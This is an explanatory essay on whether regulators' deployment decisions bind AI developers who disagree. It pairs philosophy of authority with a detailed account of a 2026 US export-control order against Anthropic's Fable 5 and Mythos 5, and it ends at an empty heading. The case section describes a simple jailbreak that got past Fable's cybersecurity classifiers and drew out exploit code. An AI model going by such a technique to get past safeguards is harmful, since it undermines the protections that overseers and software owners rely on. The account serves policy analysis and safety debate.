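# When Regulators' Decisions About AI Deployment Bind Developers Who Disagree

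## What it means for a decision to bind someone who thinks it is wrong

A deployment decision settles whether, when and on what terms a developer may make an AI model available for use. Deployment here includes public release, access for a few selected customers, and use inside the developer's company. Proposals for regulation focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

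An approver is any person or body, public or private, whose agreement the developer needs before it deploys, such as a government licensing agency or a review board that the company itself set up. Approvers make mistakes, and developers sometimes wrongly believe that an approver has made one. Either way, somebody's judgement has to prevail. The philosophical question is whether the developer has a duty to let the approver's judgement prevail or merely has to put up with it.

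### The forms a decision can take

An approver can do more than say yes or no. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early proposal for governing frontier models, describes a range from unrestricted release to no release, with release under added safeguards in between. An approver can refuse permission, or grant it on conditions, such as requiring the developer to first train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can delay by asking for more tests or by not answering, and where a rival may release a better model within months, a long delay can hurt the developer almost as much as a refusal. It can restrict who uses the model, or for what. It can also order the recall of a model that people already use.

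*Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. *Article 3* defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems. Withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means getting a system back from those who have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, there is nothing to send back, so a recall in practice means switching off access.

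The effect on a developer who disagrees also depends on whether the decision comes before or after release. Licensing forbids an activity until a public body permits it, as with new medicines. The alternative is to let developers release what they like and penalise those who then break the safety rules. Under licensing, a developer who disagrees has to wait even if the agency never explains itself, whereas under after-the-fact enforcement the model is already in use and the authority has to act first. The two can overlap, as in the scheme that Anderljung and colleagues outlined, where a developer keeps its licence only as long as it can show that it meets the safety standards. They also pointed out that companies test models with outside workers and use them internally before any wide release, so a rule that covers only the public launch may apply only after the model has been used a good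 deal.

### Power, validity and authority

To say that a decision binds a developer can mean that someone can force the developer to comply, that the decision is legally valid, or that the developer has a moral duty to comply. Any one of these can easily be true without the others.

Power is the ability to make people comply, by force or by threat. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, an abridged chapter of *In Defense of Anarchism*, remarked that a thief with a gun has power over him but no right to his wallet. A decision is legally valid if a body with the legal power to make it did so in the way the law requires. Legitimate authority is a right to decide that gives others a duty to comply, even when they think the decision is mistaken.

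A decision may be enforceable, legally valid or morally binding without being either of the others. Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a model. In the first case, an energy ministry official with no legal role in AI threatens to cut off Larkfield's electricity if the release goes ahead. He has the power to do this, but no legal or moral authority over the release. In the second case, a licensing board refuses the release by a proper vote under a statute in force, but the generals who seized the country last year wrote that statute to silence their critics. The refusal is valid law, but the board has no means of enforcement, Larkfield's servers are abroad, and it is hard to see why Larkfield would owe the generals obedience. In the third case, there is no statute or threat, but Larkfield and its competitors have publicly promised to follow the rulings of a panel of independent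 scientists, and the panel votes to hold the model back. If promises like this one create duties, Larkfield has a duty to wait, even though no court would enforce it and Larkfield's own engineers think the panel misread the tests.

An established regulator in a democracy will usually have power and legal validity, but neither is evidence that it has authority, meaning a right to be obeyed. The philosopher N. P. Adams argues in *In Defense of Content-Independence* that if the United States repealed the constitutional amendment that abolished slavery, the laws that followed would not morally oblige anyone to support slavery. Public acceptance does not settle the matter either, because people may be wrong to believe that a regulator has this right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised October 2025) reserves the term "de facto authority" for a state that people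 generally obey because many of them believe it has a right to rule.

Philosophers also disagree about what legitimate authority includes. Some use the term to mean only that a state is justified in issuing and enforcing its rules, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey them. Others mean that the state can create duties by giving orders, the sense that matters most for a developer who disagrees. On an intermediate view, subjects must not obstruct the authority but need not do everything it commands. Larkfield might then be wrong to hide its test results from a regulator's inspectors but have no duty to follow the regulator's ruling on release.

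### The puzzle, and Wolff's challenge

Suppose a lawful agency forbids Larkfield to release its model. If release would be too dangerous, Larkfield already had sufficient reason to hold the model back, and the order adds nothing to that reason. If release would be safe and useful, Larkfield has more reason on balance to release the model, and obeying the order means acting against what it has most reason to do. The order therefore seems either unnecessary or harmful, and it is unclear how it could ever create a duty.

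The order is evidence that Larkfield may have missed something, as is often the case, and a sensible developer will look again. But if the agency's finding persuades Larkfield, as a doctor's diagnosis might persuade a patient, then Larkfield no longer disagrees. The hard case is the developer who has weighed the finding and still thinks it is wrong.

Penalties don't solve the puzzle either. They give Larkfield a reason to comply, but it is the same sort of reason that the thief gives his victim. Adams points out that the strength of such a reason depends on the threat. The victim has a very strong reason to hand over his wallet if the thief threatens to kill him, but hardly any if the threat is a weak poke in the arm. A company that follows the rules only because the fine exceeds the expected profit will break them when it no longer does.

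The dilemma assumes that a right answer exists before anybody decides, but sometimes none does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a government setting a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Nothing about the road makes 55 right and 56 wrong, but drivers are safer with a common limit than without one. A rule about how many weeks of outside testing a model needs may be similar. This helps with only some disputes, because the developer usually believes that there was a right answer and that the approver got it wrong.

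Wolff used the puzzle to argue against all political authority. He defined obedience strictly, as doing what someone tells you to do "*because* he tells you to do it". A person who is persuaded by the reasons behind a command is not obeying anyone, since a friend could have given her the same reasons. Wolff argued that anyone who can choose and reason has a standing obligation to take responsibility for what they do, which means finding out the facts, predicting the consequences, examining the principles involved and making the final decision oneself. He called a person who does this autonomous. An autonomous person may do what someone else says, but never because that person said it. A state that claims authority demands that people do what it says because it says so. Wolff therefore concluded that no state has a right to the obedience of autonomous people, a position called philosophical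 anarchism.

Wolff still thought people could have reasons to comply with the law. On a sinking ship, he wrote, he might follow the captain's orders because confusion would endanger everyone, but he would do the same for any passenger whose orders the others were following. Larkfield could similarly keep its model offline because openly defying a licensing agency would encourage companies that are more reckless. Wolff would not object to that reasoning, only to the claim that the agency had a right to Larkfield's compliance.

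It is unclear how much of this applies to AI developers. Wolff granted that it can be reasonable to give up some autonomy, as when he puts himself in his doctor's hands, and he wondered whether it is ever reasonable not to in a world of technical expertise. *A Critique of Pure Anarchism* (2020), a reply to him, attributes to Wolff the view that people are "normally" obliged to remain autonomous, which leaves room for exceptions. Evaluating frontier models is highly technical, so it may be one of them, though developers may reply that they are the ones with the expertise. Wolff's argument also rests on the moral responsibility of individuals, and a company does not obviously have a conscience to protect. Its managers and engineers do, but a chief executive who relies on Wolff to reject a regulator's instruction to withhold a model would have to accept the same argument from an engineer who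 rejects the company's instruction to release it.

### Reasons that do not depend on the merits

If a mistaken decision can create a duty, the duty must come from who made the decision and how, because the decision is wrong on its merits. Philosophers call this kind of reason to comply content-independent, and most theorists of authority agree that a legitimate authority's orders provide such reasons.

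Adams explains the idea with a parent who tells a child to go to bed. The child would still have a reason to obey if the parent had said "eat your peas" instead, but would have none if a stranger had given the order to go to bed. The reason depends on who gives the order. The content determines what the child has to do, but not whether there is a reason to do it or how much that reason weighs. For Larkfield, the test is whether the agency's order would have had the same force if the agency had decided differently, and whether an identical letter from a competitor would have created any duty.

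Authority, if it exists, therefore has to cover some errors. If people were bound only by correct orders, they would have to work out the right answer themselves before they knew whether to obey, and the authority could not settle disagreements or coordinate what people do. But a content-independent reason can still be outweighed. Adams also holds that an authority loses its authority by commanding something egregiously unjust, because the command shows that its judgement is fundamentally flawed. Adams's solution relies on Joseph Raz's theory that an authority is legitimate if people would act more in line with the reasons that apply to them by following it than by following their own judgement. Raz also thought that a legitimate order replaces some of the subject's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. This replacement can have limits. For example, an employer's instruction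 may rule out the objection that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the work is dangerous.

Not everyone believes that the law supplies reasons like these. Gur (2011), in *Are Legal Rules Content-Independent Reasons?*, quotes another writer's remark that few people think they have a reason to act "simply and only" because the law requires it, and tries to reconcile this intuition with content-independence. *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?* defends the firmer view that we very often have moral reasons to obey the law because it is the law, and that these reasons frequently amount to an obligation. Neither position requires the developer to change its mind. An authority can be satisfied with obedience without agreement, so a developer can comply under protest by obeying the decision while disputing it in public or challenging it through lawful channels. Refusal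 means openly declining to do what the decision requires.

### What the developer disagrees about

Whether a content-independent reason still applies when a developer disagrees depends on what the disagreement is about. The developer may dispute the facts about the model. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, the AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and the developer may think the approver has overestimated either one. Or both sides may accept the same estimate, say a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model contributes to a serious cyberattack within a year, and disagree about whether that risk is acceptable given the benefits. More testing can narrow a dispute about the estimate, but it cannot by itself show how much risk a society ought to tolerate.

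Other complaints concern the approver. The developer may deny that the approver has jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the matter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives a current example. US export-control law regulates transfers across borders, but it isn't clear what counts as an export when a model stays in the United States and customers abroad use it through the cloud. The developer may also suspect the approver's motives, for instance if an official owns shares in a competitor or wants to punish the company for criticising the government.

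Disputes about facts and acceptable risk concern the content of a decision. A legitimate approver's decision is supposed to settle such disputes, so a developer who thinks the approver misjudged the risk still has a duty to comply, unless the error is so gross that it discredits the approver's judgement in general. Complaints about jurisdiction and motive threaten the duty more because they challenge the authority it is meant to come from. They don't establish whether the model is safe, though. A corrupt official may be right that it is dangerous, and the developer should then hold it back because of the danger. Real objections tend to be mixed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which announced that the company was complying with a June 2026 order against two of its models, disputed the seriousness of the flaw, the standard for a recall and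 the fairness of the process.

Developers can also find a decision too lax. The approver may have overlooked a worrying test result, or may tolerate more risk than the developer does. An agency may deny having a power that it has, or approve a model because the government wants a domestic company to win. The developer's position is then different, because a licence lifts a prohibition on deployment without creating a duty to deploy. Adams notes that many laws permit or empower instead of commanding. A developer who thinks its own model too dangerous can leave the licence unused without disobeying anybody. A developer that does release the model remains responsible for what happens afterwards, since on Wolff's account people remain responsible for their actions even when they have submitted to someone else's judgement.

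A developer may still have to deploy a model for other reasons, for example because a customer contract or a separate government order requires it. A developer that believes the agency wrongly approved a competitor's model can't fix the mistake by holding back a release of its own, but it can publish its evidence, ask the agency to reconsider, or go to court if the law allows.

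## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it. Because the company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order eighteen days later. According to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, the US government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

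### The launch

In April, Anthropic shared its Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute widely. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that by early June about 200 firms had access through an invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing.

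On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's fullest account of the affair. Fable's most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

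Users can sometimes get past such safeguards with unusual prompts, which is called jailbreaking. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. According to Anthropic, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The company also said at launch that it probably couldn't make any model completely immune. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before the launch, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model this capable.

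President Trump had already told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is challenging in court (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

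### The letter and the shutdown

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as remaining in force until the Commerce Department sent another letter revising or rescinding it.

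Lutnick's letter gave a legal ground for the order but no evidence. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that the company had to work out from conversations with officials that the issue was a jailbreak.

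The order's text did not bar Americans from using either model. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so keeping the models online would have meant violating the order whenever a foreign user logged in. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, though that figure does not appear in Anthropic's statements. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The company later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect information about users' citizenship, which would make it possible to respond more selectively to a similar order.

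### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that it now needs an export licence for a stated item or transaction. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, administers most US controls on exports of civilian technology with military uses. It normally publishes its controls, so any exporter can look up whether a product needs a licence. An is-informed letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement without first changing the published rules.

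The regulation that Lutnick relied on, as published by BIS, lets the bureau notify a company individually when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The company may then apply for a licence, but the bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so an application is unlikely to succeed unless the company changes the bureau's mind about the risk. Ignoring the notice carries administrative or criminal penalties, like any other breach of a licence requirement, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes in *BIS Issues New Guidance on Diversion Risk*.

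The general law on rulemaking usually requires a US agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before the rule takes effect. Congress exempted export-control functions from that law, with narrow exceptions, in a statute available on GovInfo. Acting without notice makes sense because a warning would give foreign buyers time to stock up. But it also means that the affected company may first hear the government's case after it has already had to comply.

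The bureau had used such letters for years before the Anthropic case. In 2022 it sent them to chip companies ahead of a public rule restricting sales to China. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) quotes a lawyer who complained that the resulting restrictions were not on the public control list and did not apply equally. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that the chip letters typically concerned dealings with specific parties in China. The Anthropic order was far broader, covering every foreign national in the world. Lawyers dispute whether the department had the power to issue it.

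### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-chair of a council that advises the president. Sacks wrote on X the day after the order that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. By Sacks's account, Amodei refused, and the administration then issued the order "reluctantly".

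Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He argued that the company had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so it could hardly dismiss a jailbreak that made the weapon usable. New Kerala (2026) quotes him as saying that neither the trusted partner nor the government accepted Anthropic's view that the flaw wasn't serious.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its 12 June statement, the company said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence at that point.

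On 30 June Anthropic gave more details. Its first statement had not mentioned that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said it had repeated the exercise on other models and that every one it tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The company described the work as routine defensive security that Fable's classifiers blocked only as a precaution.

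The two sides disagree partly about what makes a jailbreak serious. Sacks stressed that users could get past a barrier Anthropic itself had presented as essential. Anthropic asked what an attacker would gain over using models already on the market. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a technique can defeat a safeguard without unlocking anything especially dangerous. Anthropic's claim is easier to test because the company named the models it used for comparison. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable, not everything a determined attacker might obtain with the same technique.

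Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has held government advisory roles, examined the flaw at Anthropic's request. Fortune (2026) reported her finding that the jailbreak was easy, requiring little more than the words "fix this code", but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Their argument matters more than the number of signatures, particularly as many security professionals wanted to use the models. An assessment of misuse alone would miss the harm to defenders, who also ask models to find and repair flaws to protect their own software.

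### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials almost every day. Tom Brown, a co-founder and chief compute officer, met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this had helped reduce friction. Officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed their security concerns.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained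 under the original restriction, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the technology, since the government could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

Under a third letter, dated 30 June, a licence was "no longer required" for the Mythos or Fable models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic announced the decision that day and restored access on 1 July. S&P Global (2026) later described the outcome as a partial reversal, but that fits only the letter of 26 June.

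The release came with conditions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing.

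Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often. So the company eventually made the kind of fix that Sacks said it had refused to make. A fix was therefore possible within about two and a half weeks, but that doesn't show that the flaw was dangerous enough to justify taking the models offline in the meantime.

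### What remains disputed

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what tests the department had relied on, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the government had asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before issuing the order. Duncan (2026), reporting on the letter for the Washington Post, noted that the government had still offered no official explanation.

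Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, gave a partial answer at a congressional hearing in July. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval.

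Kessler testified about who was responsible for assessing the risk, but not about what the assessors found. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both its original and its improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view accurately, the government needs a further argument for the order, perhaps that even strong safeguards were inadequate for a model with Mythos's abilities. Officials have not made such an argument publicly.

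It is also unclear what Anthropic refused to do before 12 June. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, which supports part of Sacks's account. The claim that he also refused to fix the flaw rests on Sacks and other administration accounts. Neither of Anthropic's posts mentions either request. The difference matters for judging the company's conduct, because refusing to withdraw a product over a flaw the company considers minor is more defensible than refusing to fix the flaw.

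Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as vindicating the Pentagon's break with the company. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. But Anthropic had spent months warning publicly that Mythos was dangerous, and a security researcher quoted by Kahn said that a company that repeatedly calls its product a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

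### Compliance under protest

Anthropic took the models offline, disputed the decision publicly and negotiated for their return. It did not challenge the order in court, although one of its customers did. Its compliance does not show that it recognised a duty to obey, because it faced criminal penalties and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it strong reasons to comply whatever it thought of the government's authority. By Sacks's account, Amodei had refused a request, but the company obeyed once it received a legal order.

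In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but objected that this order met none of those standards. It also warned that recalling models whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases, because no company can currently prevent every jailbreak.

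Amodei had made a similar argument days earlier in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. As Rozenshtein recounts, he wanted officials to be able to stop or discourage the release of any frontier model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In the June order, the government used the kind of power he had called for, but without the safeguards he wanted. It relied on its own assessment, published no standard for what counted as an unacceptable risk, and dealt with one company by private letter.

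Anthropic's complaints were specific enough for a regulator to act on. Officials could have disclosed the evidence, explained the threshold and tested rival models in the same way. After winning back access, the company kept calling for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, even though it could have tried to rely on its improved relationship with the administration instead. Both points weigh against a sceptic's possible objection that Anthropic's position is too convenient, since few real procedures are perfect and a developer can endorse regulation in principle while objecting to every actual decision.

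### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, announced a restricted launch of its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown the model to the government and had planned to make it generally available, but at the government's request it started with a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable procedure. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

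No export-control order compelled OpenAI to wait. A 2 June executive order had created a framework for companies to show models to the government before release, and it expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and nobody outside OpenAI can be sure how much the Anthropic order influenced OpenAI's decision. But Kessler's testimony supports the general point. Asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

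Officials also asked OpenAI, a rival, to limit its release, which is some evidence that the government didn't act only out of hostility to Anthropic. The government may still have treated the two companies unequally, since OpenAI received a request before its launch and kept its selected partners online, while Anthropic received an order after its launch and had to disconnect everyone.

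## Which public bodies can block a model under present law

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with export controls, but no US federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model domestically. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models let regulators take one off the market, but they don't require advance approval either. China comes closest to licensing, because its regulators vet chatbots and similar services before the public can use them.

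### The European Union

The AI Act makes the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Under the timetable EU legislators adopted in 2024, the Commission could start using its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

Suppose Larkfield sells a frontier model in Europe and the AI Office doubts its safety testing. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents the Act requires Larkfield to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, which roughly means a large-scale danger to health, safety, security or fundamental rights from the most capable models. A panel of independent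 scientists can prompt such an investigation by alerting the office.

The Commission can then use Article 93 to request that Larkfield comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If Larkfield intentionally or negligently fails to comply, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Larkfield would face the same maximum fine if it withheld information or refused access for an evaluation.

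Under Article 93, the Commission can request steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Withdrawal or recall only has to meet the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". A developer could reasonably argue that these more drastic measures need at least as much evidence, and the EU's general principle of proportionality would support this argument.

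A provider has to notify the Commission when a model's training reaches 10^25 computing operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, but doesn't need a licence to release it. The duties apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a developer that uses a model only in house.

The Act does require a check before sale for high-risk AI systems, which are products for particular sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. In this check, called conformity assessment, the provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Most providers can do the assessment themselves. For some biometric systems, and for products such as medical devices that already need outside inspection, a notified body has to agree. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that national governments designate to inspect products. If one refuses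 a certificate, the provider can't lawfully sell the system in the EU.

As of late 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems had yet to take effect. Even when they do, a notified body will assess a product for its intended use, not decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release. A supplier that builds Larkfield's model into a diagnostic tool might need a certificate, but Larkfield does not.

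### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Fable 5. The administration had considered stricter versions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made vetting mandatory, and a draft that Trump abandoned in May would have given the government access to a model for 90 days instead of 30. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves new medicines.

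The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its unreleased model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The 30 days run before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer.

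OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to voluntary government testing of their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The order adds a formal category of covered models and gives the government a role in choosing who gets early access to them. It contains no criteria for that choice, according to the law firm analysis in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

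Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section shall be construed to authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Agencies therefore can't cite Section 3 as their legal basis for requiring a licence, but they can still use powers that other laws give them, which Section 5 expressly preserves. This makes the clause narrower than the ban on licensing it is often taken to be. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue under Section 3(c) alone.

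The Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic under a different legal power, which Trump's order left intact. The Center for American Progress calls the controls a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer, and they are hard to reconcile with the order's stated preference for voluntary cooperation.

In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, described the order as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing formal licensing. The briefing's greater concern was that the scheme might miss dangerous models, because developers could decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

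### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the order's deadline, but it did not publish the document. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the administration would not necessarily broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Officials went through the framework with a group of companies on 4 August, and Fortune (2026) reported that those companies agreed to it.

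Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it applies only to models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national security risks and are closed, meaning that their developers keep control of the underlying files. The framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Several officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review.

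Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This makes the tests more informative, since late training and new safeguards can change how a model behaves. It also means the developer learns of any objection when the product is nearly finished and a delay is most expensive.

The exclusion of open models, whose files anyone can download, is harder to understand as a safety measure. A developer can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't retrieve copies of an open one, so a review before release would matter more for open models. The exclusion makes more sense if the administration mainly wanted to protect open development, or thought open models were not yet capable enough to need review.

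Secrecy is a particular problem for smaller developers. Under the executive order, the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", and Axios found that companies not invited to the August meeting knew nothing about the framework's contents. A company whose next model might be covered can't plan for a threshold it has never seen. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

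In September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to release the framework, according to Semafor. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued several agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. In its complaint, it called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

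The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold everything it had found. Protect Democracy posted the government's list of the withheld documents online, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes it. The list includes the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 records identifying trusted partners to AI companies. On legal authority, the government pointed only to a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and adds that it came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

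The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and would reveal confidential customer lists. Both arguments are plausible for some of the material. Hostile states might learn from a published cyber benchmark what the NSA can measure, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. The arguments are less convincing for the whole framework, which should also cover ordinary matters such as confidentiality and the protection of companies' intellectual property. The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified.

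### Whether this is licensing in fact

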